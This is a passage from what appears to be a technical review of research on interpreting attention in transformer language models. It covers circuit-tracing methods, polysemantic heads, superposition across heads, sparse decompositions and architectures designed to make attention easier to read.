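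Because ACC++ keeps removing candidates until the attention drops, it also finds components that can stand in for each other, which tests of one component at a time would miss. It cannot discover backup heads, however, because it recalculates only one attention weight at a time. It also leaves out smaller contributions that pushed in the same direction, because it stops as soon as the weight falls below a threshold, which Franco and colleagues set with a rule of thumb.

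ACC++ also has larger gaps. Every connection in the circuit leads to a head's attention weight, so the circuit explains why a head attended but not how the information in its values came about. When an MLP block wrote the signal that attracted attention, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the block to write it.

### Do the signals mean anything?

ACC++ finds directions that cause attention, but these may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. To test whether they do, Franco and colleagues collected texts in which each signal was strong and had a language model write a short description of it. A second step had a language model use the description to tell texts with a strong signal from random ones. The median accuracy was 0.70 for signals in GPT-2 small, 0.65 in Pythia-160M and 0.60 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.76 for features from sparse autoencoders in earlier work.

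A signal counts as interpretable if its description fits the strong examples more often than the random ones by a statistically significant margin. By this standard, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma 2 2B. The standard is lenient, since a vague description can meet it. The lower share in Gemma raises concern about using the method on much larger models, though three models from different families can't show that size is the cause.

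The descriptions did help explain a difference between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the name task fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. One name mover (a head that copies the correct name to the output) was important in both groups but received different signals in each. When the correct name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", which led the name mover to attend to that name. When the correct name came first, this signal couldn't identify it, so the name mover relied on more general cues about repeated structure.

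In Pythia-160M, the prompts grouped instead by small differences in wording. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits separated first by sentence structure and then by language. Franco and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that models use many of the same heads for this task in different languages, but they also found that the signals reaching those heads were often specific to one language. Circuits differed more between less closely related languages. The correlation between circuit difference and genetic distance between languages was 0.88, but it is based on only four languages, which give six pairs. A list of the heads in a circuit would show none of these differences, because the same heads appear on both sides of the comparison.

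## Does each attention head do one job?

Most of the methods so far produce a list of heads or of connections between them. A head that copies names in one prompt may do something unrelated in the next, so such a list explains less than it would if each head did one job. Finding the right head doesn't always isolate the flow of information that mattered. Ablation can show that a head is important, but it can't by itself show which of the head's functions mattered. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them.

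In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied what individual heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku do on ordinary text. They used a tool, also called HeadVis, that displays a head's attention on a broad sample of texts and splits its scores and outputs into contributions from features. Earlier studies had explained some of these heads on a single narrow task. The researchers conclude that a head's behaviour across all texts rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

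### Three behaviours in one head

One of these heads, in an early layer, attends from a line break to the previous line break. With help from character-counting heads in the previous layer, it computes the length of the current line. HeadVis showed that the same head does two other things. Claude's tokenizer cuts the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also joins the pieces of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

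These might be three descriptions of one behaviour, since different tokens can produce similar queries and keys. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the queries, keys and written vectors for the pairs of tokens where the head wrote the longest vectors. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Years, words and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three sets. The clusters in the written vectors are the safest evidence, because the spread of queries and keys depends partly on their arbitrary coordinates. They use PCA only to suggest hypotheses, because a direction of high variation may have little effect on the attention scores. But few of the texts they read showed the head doing anything else.

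When the researchers kept a prompt fixed and changed only the year, this simple head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later years. Neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed this limit.

### Many examples of one job

Kamath and colleagues had earlier studied a head that attends to the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The texts on which this head is most active contain no multiple-choice questions. Under PCA, its queries, keys and written vectors form one continuous cloud rather than separate clusters.

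The features give a better idea of what the head does. Luger and colleagues examined a multiple-choice question, a program that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, a feature at the source marked some content as relevant, and a feature at the destination indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. The head then copied the content. This looks like one general job of identifying what the model is about to mention again. But the features differed between examples, so the head might instead have many separate behaviours with a similar form.

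To decide between these, they multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that gave similar keys. The closest ones also marked relevant content, although they were nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream. For example, if two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and W_K has the single row (1, 1), both produce the key 1. Every query then gives them the same score, so the head treats them as the same. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

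The measurement compares angles between keys, so the result depends partly on their arbitrary coordinates. Luger and colleagues only guess that the head has one job. They examined a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on every text.

### A head that looks for what doesn't belong

Another head, in a middle layer, attends mostly between place names, with some people and sports teams. Luger and colleagues noticed that it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In sentences they wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

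A systematic test used 185 generated sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's token attended most to the foreign city. A head that ignored geography would produce this result about 20 percent of the time.

In same-set suppression, a head lowers the scores of items that belong together. Suppose a country and one of its cities both have the vector (1, 0), a foreign city has (0, 1), and the QK matrix has the rows (−1, 0) and (0, 0). When the head attends from the country, the country's city gets a score of −1 and the foreign city gets 0, so softmax gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The foreign city gets more weight only because the other city's score is negative.

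The real head works in much the same way. The researchers subtracted the average query from each country's query and the average key from each city's key. The cosine between a country's query and the keys of its own cities was then −0.47 on average, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a cosine of 0.17, so the query and key weights turn a similarity into its opposite. (The size of the −0.47 again depends partly on the coordinates.)

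On ordinary text the rule is much harder to recognise. Some of the head's examples aren't about places, and others mention only places in the same region. In one text, the token "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", gave 87 percent of its attention to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The pair of features that contributed most to this score was Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and Zambia at "a".

The text was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues searched for a head that attended from "a" to that name, and found one in an earlier layer that writes these Zambian features. This is key composition: the later head attended to "a" because the earlier head had written the information there, so nobody could have explained the later head's attention from the tokens alone.

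Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, reduced it to 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. The low values for Zambia and Lusaka fit the idea of suppression. But the other countries don't match Zambia either, and most of them produced far less attention on "a" than Ivory Coast did, so the mismatch can explain only part of the 0.87. The roles are also reversed, because the place that doesn't belong is at the destination here. Luger and colleagues think their test sentences isolated one narrow case of a broader behaviour.

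### Three obstacles

A head can have several unrelated behaviours, as the line-width head does. Researchers call such a head polysemantic. Several heads can also share one behaviour, so that none of them makes sense alone. A behaviour may also need many dimensions, which may be why the answer-selection head is so hard to describe. Splitting a polysemantic head into parts could make it readable, while a shared behaviour has to be assembled from parts of several heads. But a behaviour that needs 60 dimensions remains hard to understand even after someone has isolated it perfectly.

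Luger and colleagues also distinguish heads from neurons. A neuron always writes the same vector, multiplied by its activity. Suppose a neuron writes in the direction (1, 1, 0) and has an activity of 2 for both French text and dates. Later layers receive (2, 2, 0) in either case, so they can distinguish the two only by using the outputs of other neurons. Information spread across neurons like this is in superposition, so a polysemantic neuron always involves superposition if the model can distinguish its meanings.

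A head doesn't have this restriction, because the vector it writes depends on the token it attends to. It might write (2, 0, 0) when it attends to the "1" of a year and (0, 2, 0) when it attends to "interpret". A later component that reads only the first coordinate then responds to years but not to long words, without help from any other head. The three behaviours of the line-width head also begin at different destination tokens, so they should rarely compete for the same attention. Luger and colleagues don't know whether superposition also plays a part in that head. They suggest building a separate head for each behaviour and checking whether the three together reproduce the original's output.

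One way to start separating a head's jobs is to split the head into its singular directions. *Beyond Components* (2025) did this for head 9.6 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers. The strongest direction singles out the first token of the text, whatever the task, and another separates people from their actions. But a head's behaviours, like features, need not match its singular directions.

Some evidence suggests that heads with one clear function are unusual. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels and classified their attention by operation, excluding attention sinks. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. But this result depends on how finely the operations are divided. The answer-selection head could also look like a mixture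 of operations if someone counted multiple-choice questions and dialogues separately.

### Is there superposition across heads?

A layer would have superposition across heads if it performed more behaviours than it has heads by using a different combination of heads for each. Anthropic published a toy model of this in January 2024. The researchers defined five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern and a fixed, random OV matrix, and trained a small two-head model to reproduce the features' combined output.

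The model learned two numbers for each feature f, which give its share in each head. If m_f is the vector of these two numbers, A_f the feature's attention pattern and O_f its OV matrix, then each head uses a weighted sum of the five patterns and the same weighted sum of the five matrices. Adding up the two heads gives

Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) A_f O_g,

where each term moves the information that O_g selects along the pattern A_f. The terms with f = g are the correct ones, and all the others are errors. An error disappears if m_f and m_g are at right angles, but no more than two nonzero vectors in a plane can all be at right angles to one another. With five features, the model must therefore either drop some of them or accept errors, although a final step that sets negative outputs to zero can remove some of these.

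When the OV matrices were sparse (most of their entries were zero), the five vectors formed an arrangement after training that strongly resembled the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. With dense matrices, there was usually no sign of superposition.

The toy model shows that sharing heads in this way can help, but it was given the five attention patterns and only had to mix them, while a real head has to compute its own. Luger and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the toy model, doubt that such models capture something that happens in real heads. They suspect that superposition across heads exists, but in May 2026 they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. A convincing example would be a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when you look at several together. The heads that help Claude break lines don't qualify, because each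 of them makes sense by itself.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, come closest to such a case. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into rank-1 pieces. The pieces are trained so that the model needs only a few of them for any given input, and removing any combination of the others, even the most damaging one, leaves the output about the same. A piece of the query or key weights can span all the heads in a layer, so the method doesn't assume that each head is a separate unit.

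In the layer studied most closely, one head gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token, and several others give that token a substantial share. One piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights, both active on almost every token, seem to cause this in several heads at once. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference.

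This is good evidence that the heads share a behaviour, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't call it superposition. They reserve that term for a layer that spreads more computations across a set of heads than there are heads in the set. The example also fails the test Luger and colleagues proposed, because the behaviour is visible in the strongest head alone. The heads may cooperate for a simpler reason, which is that they seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream and so could together carry more information about the previous token than one head could. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak. If it is correct, the behaviour needs more dimensions than one head has.

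### Features of a whole layer's output

If heads aren't the right units, researchers can try to learn better ones. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) train a sparse autoencoder on the mixed values of all the heads in a layer, joined into one long vector before W_O acts on it. A feature can then draw on one head or several. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the input to each feature is a sum over heads and source tokens, so we can easily see where the information came from.

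In most layers of GPT-2 small, 8 to 21 features were active per token on average. Replacing a layer's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 76 to 99 percent of the output's benefit to the model's predictions, where 0 percent corresponds to deleting the output. The researchers inspected 30 features per layer and could interpret 80 percent of them. Results were weaker in the one layer of Gemma 2B they tested, where 90 features were active per token, the reconstruction preserved 75 percent of the benefit, and 66 percent of the inspected features were interpretable.

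They then read through the ten features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and estimated that at least 90 percent of the heads have several unrelated roles. This figure may be too high, since features that look unrelated can belong to one general job. The association between a head and a feature also depends partly on the arbitrary scale of the head's values.

The features have helped explain why models have several induction heads that appear to do the same thing. Based on the features, some of these heads seemed to respond mainly after a long repeated passage and others after a short one, and further tests confirmed this. But this kind of autoencoder works on information the heads have already moved, so it can't explain why they attended where they did. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added similar features to graphs of a model's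 computation and found them less useful than expected. Many were easy to guess from the features already in the graph.

### Units that move information

Jermyn and colleagues, at Anthropic, also developed multi-token transcoders, which imitate the whole step from source to destination. Each unit computes an activity at every source token, as a sparse autoencoder would. It then moves this activity using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes a fixed vector at the destination, scaled by the activity that arrives. For example, a unit might have an activity of 4 at "lost" and mix two heads in the proportions 0.5 and 1. If a later token gives "lost" a weight of 0.9 in the first head and 0.3 in the second, the unit's weight is 0.5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The later token therefore receives an activity of 4 × 0.75 = 3, and the unit writes its vector there at three times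 the basic length.

Many of the transcoder's 100,000 units on an 18-layer model had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. When the researchers restricted every unit to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy. The restricted units also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

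They took this as moderate evidence for superposition across heads. It shows that single heads are poor units, but heads that cooperate without superposition would produce the same result. If two induction heads each carry part of the information about "lost", a unit that can use only one of them will miss the rest, even if no two behaviours overlap.

The boundaries between layers may be just as artificial. In another experiment, Jermyn and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on the values of layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same combined error.

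Because multi-token transcoders reuse the model's attention patterns, they don't explain those patterns either. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns its own patterns. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace a layer's heads with thousands of small heads trained to reproduce the layer's output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the original 12, and only the 64 most active write at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 replace the original 32, with 128 active at each token. Each small head reads one direction at the source and writes one direction at the destination, but its queries and keys have as many dimensions as an original head's. To save parameters, groups of 64 or 128 small heads share the same query and key weights.

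The units in Llama 3.1 8B show unusually clearly how the model reads an addition problem. In "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. For the second number, the conditions are that it ends in 2, is between 55 and 99, and is between 38 and 63. Only 62 meets all of these.

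He and colleagues also had a language model describe units and predict their behaviour from the descriptions. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-160M, the units did better in 6, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. However, in tests of different starting weights, their reconstruction left about 11 percent of the variation in the layer's output unexplained. Most of the units also stayed inactive.

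They counted the original heads needed to account for 90 percent of each unit's output in Pythia-160M. About half the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, and a quarter needed three or more. (The paper's main text says instead that about 25 percent of units are spread over several heads.) One unit that predicts a repeated "you" came almost equally from two induction heads. Both heads perform induction by themselves, so this too looks more like cooperation than like the hidden behaviour Luger and colleagues are looking for.

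The first version of the paper reported a failed search for units that work together through query or key composition. In the 2026 version, He and colleagues replaced every part of a toy transformer with a sparse one and reported clean circuits across the whole model. They also described induction units that match characters instead of whole tokens. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that show Lorsa units alongside the transcoder features that stand in for MLP blocks.

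### One behaviour in many pieces

Attention-output autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all use units that write in a single direction. Luger and colleagues object that this splits up behaviours that need more than one direction. A head that copies whatever it attends to follows one simple rule, but a unit with one direction can copy only one feature. Kissane and colleagues did find hundreds of induction features, each for a particular next token, such as "board". The rule these features share is hard to see from a list of them, even if each may be easy to understand.

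The pieces may not be unique. If the residual stream has three numbers, the OV matrix of a perfect copying head is the three-by-three identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. We can write it as a sum of three matrices that each copy one coordinate, but any other three directions at right angles would work as well. Sparsity helps us choose among them, because directions that match common features need fewer active units, but it still leaves us with several pieces instead of a single rule.

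Researchers can recover some of the larger behaviours after training by grouping units according to the mixture of heads each one uses. When Jermyn and colleagues did this, induction units clustered strongly together, and some had nearly identical mixtures. Other groups dealt with delimiters or with a token's position in its clause. But the sizes of the groups varied smoothly from small to large, with no natural place to stop dividing or merging. Grouping Lorsa units by shared queries and keys is even less reliable, because He and colleagues found groups whose members had no clear connection in meaning.

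Bushnaq and colleagues report that their method doesn't keep splitting behaviours into more pieces when it has room for them. When they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, the model always used between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of features in ordinary transcoders grew roughly in proportion to the space available. This is an advantage, but a stable number of pieces doesn't prove that each one is a complete behaviour, and the evidence comes mainly from small models.

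Choosing where to attend may need many dimensions too. A unit that predicts "you" by induction must match "thank" to "the previous token was thank", "with" to "the previous token was with", and so on. Each match can need its own pair of directions. Performance fell sharply when He and colleagues gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than an original head has. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of query and key features with one direction each. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more hardly improved it. They suspect that a reasonable number of such pairs can't reproduce the patterns, although a flaw in their training setup could also explain the result.

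Luger and colleagues hope that most behaviours will fit into two to six dimensions, a range in which researchers have already interpreted some features. Other behaviours may need nearly all of a head's dimensions, and nobody has yet described one of these in a way that stays accurate across ordinary text.

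## Can models be built or trained so that their attention is easier to read?

Researchers have made attention easier to read in small models and on simple tasks. Some methods train a model to use fewer attention edges or fewer weights, which leaves less to search through. Others restrict the coordinates of queries, keys and values, so that a direction or a coordinate can have a fixed meaning. Setting most of a model's weights to zero does both, but it takes by far the most compute.

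### Closing attention edges

Softmax never gives an edge a weight of exactly zero, so a penalty on large attention weights would still leave a great many small flows. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead add a switch to every edge of a model that has already been trained. The switch is either 0 or 1, and the model multiplies the edge's softmax weight by it. The probability that the switch is 1 is

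σ(q_i·k_j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−q_i·k_j)),

where q_i and k_j are the query and key that the head already computes, so the switches need no new weights. If a token's query has dot products of 4, 0 and −4 with three keys, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02, and the expected number of open edges is 1.5. Training penalises the sum of these probabilities over all edges in all layers.

On its own, this penalty would close every edge. Draye and colleagues therefore minimise the number of edges under the condition that the prediction error stays at or below a target τ. In practice, the model minimises

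(expected number of edges) + λ·(prediction error − τ),

and the training procedure raises λ when the error is above the target and lowers it when the error is below. The pressure to close edges therefore grows until the model's predictions begin to suffer. An additional term penalises the model if its output probabilities drift away from those of the original.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
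| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Text length in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Original prediction error | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so their perplexity rose by roughly 2 and 4 percent. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. A GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible edges on 64 tokens. At 0.22 percent, about 5 edges remain per head and 660 in the whole model, so most tokens receive nothing from most heads.

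Keeping the same percentage of edges helps less on long texts. In a preliminary test, Draye and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.2 1B on texts of up to 8,192 tokens and again kept about 0.4 percent of the edges. This sparse version found hidden passages in long texts about as well as a dense version did (91.9 percent against 91.8 on one test, 92.2 against 92.5 on another). But in a text of 8,192 tokens, 0.4 percent of the edges is still about 134,000 per head.

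The switches also remove most attention sinks. The model doesn't rescale the softmax weights after closing edges, so a head can write nothing by closing all its edges, without needing a sink. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token occurs mainly in the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth layer on, while in the original it remains high. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' sigmoid experiments.

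### How much smaller the circuits are

Draye and colleagues tested whether fewer edges make a model easier to explain. They patched heads and edges one at a time, ranked them by their effect, and counted how many of the top-ranked ones they had to keep to preserve 90 percent of the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated series of letters, this took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse version. Most of those 9 heads showed a clean induction pattern.

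They repeated the comparison on the name task (indirect object identification), the task of completing a later year, and a task about documenting program code. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Results for the name task fall within these ranges in both GPT-2 and OLMo, though the paper shows them only as curves. Some of the difference may come from ranking components by testing them one at a time. This underrates heads that have backups, so the dense model may need more components partly because they are poorly ranked.

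Sparse attention also makes feature graphs easier to trace. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, on both versions of GPT-2. In ten graphs, explaining 90 percent of one feature's effect on another took an average of 16 times fewer edges and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. The calculation took minutes instead of hours, because closed edges have no effect and can be skipped.

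In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", for example, features for "large" raise the logit of "small". Five heads carry 80 percent of this effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Draye and colleagues could then trace the five heads' attention to "large" to keys shaped by features for "opposite" and "large", and to queries shaped by features for bracketed text.

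### The same loss from a different computation

A similar prediction error is weak evidence that two models work the same way. If one model gives the correct tokens at two positions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and another gives them both 0.6, their average error is identical. The term that compares output probabilities penalizes differences like this, but it doesn't restrict how the sparse model computes its output.

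Draye and colleagues found that the two GPT-2 versions shared 40 to 50 percent of their most important heads on the name task and the year task. This overlap is hard to judge without knowing how many heads they compared, since two random lists of 60 heads out of 144 would also share about 42 percent. They then compared each sparse head's open edges with an equal number of the original head's largest attention weights. The overlap was 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. Even a faithful sparse copy might score low on this test, because many of the largest weights in GPT-2 fall on sinks and carry little information.

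They conclude that the sparse model reorganises the original's computation and isn't a pruned copy of it, and they regard this reorganisation as the purpose of the method. An explanation of the sparse GPT-2 therefore doesn't explain the original, but it is useful to someone willing to run the sparse model instead, which is only slightly less accurate.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Draye co-wrote, takes the result to suggest that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. But the sparse GPT-2 reached its low error only after 1.2 million training steps, and Draye and colleagues note that forcing a trained model to keep only a few edges per token breaks it. The extra edges are redundant in the sense that a model with different weights can work without them, but the original model may well depend on them.

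### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restrict the weights instead of the attention edges. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

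This constraint also makes individual query, key and value coordinates meaningful. Suppose W_K has the rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2). If we change coordinates with the matrix M whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1), the rows become (3, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 2). The head can still produce the same scores, but W_K now has three nonzero weights instead of two. Reordering or rescaling the coordinates preserves the zeros, but most other changes remove them. The constraint therefore favors some axes over others, which nothing in plain attention does.

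In one example, the model has to close a string in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one MLP neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later head uses the first neuron's output as one key coordinate and the second's as one value coordinate. The final token has a constant query that matches this key, so the head fetches the type of mark and the model closes the string correctly. The full circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and single coordinates) and 9 connections.

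The model uses another circuit to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One value coordinate responds to opening brackets, and a head with nearly uniform attention averages it over the text, so the result is larger in nested lists. A second head uses this average as a query coordinate. It attends to a sink in flat lists and attends elsewhere only when the average is large, so the sink is part of the algorithm and sets the threshold.

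Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict mistakes. The average is 0.2 if two of 10 tokens are opening brackets, but 0.02 if two of 100 are. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it does. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake. Predicting a new failure is better evidence for the explanation than finding a small circuit alone. However, they chose these circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

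Across 20 tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that reached a given accuracy with every other node frozen at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same prediction error. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task. More complex circuits still contained nodes that served several functions.

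### A small circuit can be the wrong one

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with simple English stories. The sparse models generally had smaller circuits on two tasks. On a third task, recognising questions, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was less. He also found that the circuits often did not describe what the unpruned models were doing.

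One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence with a name. In the full model, the relevant head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the head has no query or key nodes left and attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the head's remaining value coordinates respond almost only to names. For example, if a name has a value of 5 and four other tokens have 0, a head that gives the name a weight of 0.9 passes on 4.5, while a head with uniform attention passes on 1. The final layer normalisation amplifies this weaker signal, as it can after an ablation. The circuit gives the right answer but omits the attention pattern that made the original head selective.

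Drori also used pruning to search for a circuit that performs an absurd task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and over 95 percent accuracy, while the circuit for the real pronoun task had about 10 nodes. Since pruning can produce a compact circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, it may also produce a false circuit for a behaviour the model does have.

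A third test used sentences such as "When Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the prompts used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender, so it wasn't using this shortcut. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that gave the right pronoun a probability near 0 on such sentences.

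These failures are evidence against the pruning method, and Drori says they are only weak evidence about sparse training itself. He also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and he suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. A commenter on the post recommends removing subsets of nodes chosen at random or chosen to do damage, which makes it harder for a search to exploit errors that happen to cancel.

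Another test doesn't require choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and had a language model write a rule predicting where in a text each weight matters. A weight passed if the rule accounted for at least three quarters of its effect on new text, reliably across ten samples, and applied to no more than half of all positions. In a model from Gao and colleagues, 15 percent of the tested nonzero weights passed. In a sparse model from Drori, 9.6 percent passed, compared with 1.5 percent in its dense counterpart and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M.

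So sparse training seems to make individual weights more meaningful, although most of the nonzero ones still lack a short description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested only MLP weights, and it is unknown whether the query, key and value weights would become as meaningful.

### Gates and subtracted patterns

Two other designs change attention to improve performance. Qiu and colleagues proposed gated attention in 2025. In this design, a head multiplies its mixed values by numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the destination token. If those numbers are all 0.01, the head writes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. Qiu and colleagues report that with gating, the average share of attention on the first token fell from about 47 percent to about 5 percent.

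In the version that worked best, every value coordinate has its own gate. If the mixed value is (0.90, 1.80) and the gates are 1 and 0, the head keeps (0.90, 0). Rotating the value first would change which part the gates remove, so the gates give the values a privileged basis, as MLP neurons have. Whether single value coordinates become readable in these models is an open question, because Qiu and colleagues studied accuracy, stable training and long texts.

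Microsoft researchers introduced the Differential Transformer in 2024 to make attention less diffuse. Each head computes two attention patterns and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first. If the patterns are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and the multiple is 0.5, the result is (0.5, 0, 0), and the small weights cancel. In a retrieval test, the model gave more weight to the passage with the answer and much less to irrelevant text than an ordinary transformer did.

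The researchers didn't test whether this makes a prediction easier to explain. The resulting plot looks cleaner, but its weights can be negative and no longer represent shares of attention. Explaining why a head attended to a token would also mean explaining two sets of queries and keys instead of one.

### A fixed direction for queries and values

*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) limits the freedom to choose coordinates by adding one vector to every query and another to every value. The training software draws these vectors at random for each batch of text, rather than having the model learn them, and the finished model uses their averages. For queries, the average is 0.5 in every coordinate, so it points in the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

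The query vector adds b·k to the score of a token with key k. For example, with b = (0.5, 0.5) and the key (1, 3), it adds 2. In the second coordinate system from the earlier table, the same key is (4, 3), and b would add 3.5. A learned vector could change along with the weights, but b stays fixed, so a change of coordinates now alters the attention.

Most of the choice of coordinates in the finished model is still arbitrary, however. A matrix M leaves every score unchanged as long as Mᵀb = b. For a head with 64 dimensions, this imposes 64 conditions on the 4,096 entries of M, leaving 4,032 free. The random variation during training singles out more directions, but the finished model has only one special direction in query-key space. In the runs where the value vectors average zero, no direction in value space has a special role.

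The method is mainly meant to help optimisers that use little memory. One such optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), treats the weights like an object that moves without friction and slows down where the error is low. In plain attention, some of this motion can go into rotating a head's coordinates, which doesn't improve the predictions. Silverstein and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens. The table gives the lowest prediction error of two runs.

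| Optimiser | Plain attention | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |

ECD improved greatly, while AdamW, a version of Adam, did worse. Adam's steps already depend on the coordinate axes, so it had less to gain. ECD's improvement also depended on an unusual nonlinear function in the MLP blocks. With the function GPT-2 normally uses, ECD reached an error of 3.17 without random vectors, and adding them lowered it by only 0.03.

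Training with ECD made it possible to read which tokens a head favours regardless of the destination. For each head, Silverstein and colleagues computed the cosine between the average query vector and the key of every vocabulary token. In one first-layer head of an ECD model, "Considering", "Given" and "Overall" scored highest, and word fragments such as "oll" and "rim" scored lowest. All 12 ECD models they examined favoured words that start sentences. The top cosines averaged 0.73, compared with 0.49 in models without the added vectors, so training does make use of the fixed direction.

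The analysis has the usual weakness of reading later layers through token vectors, and the cosine depends on the key's length, which is still partly arbitrary. The product b·k would be safer, and it is also meaningful in any model with an ordinary learned query bias, because it is the same in every coordinate system. Researchers could therefore read this kind of preference without breaking the symmetry, although the fixed vector may encourage the model to develop stronger preferences.

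Silverstein and colleagues also compared the models on 14 logic puzzles. The random vectors raised the ECD models' scores by an average of 4.8 percentage points, which is less than one puzzle and, as the researchers acknowledge, not statistically significant. Models that favoured punctuation tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.72 across 11 models. The researchers looked at several classes of tokens before finding this pattern, so it needs confirmation on new models.

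### What it costs

The table compares the three methods whose developers tested interpretability.

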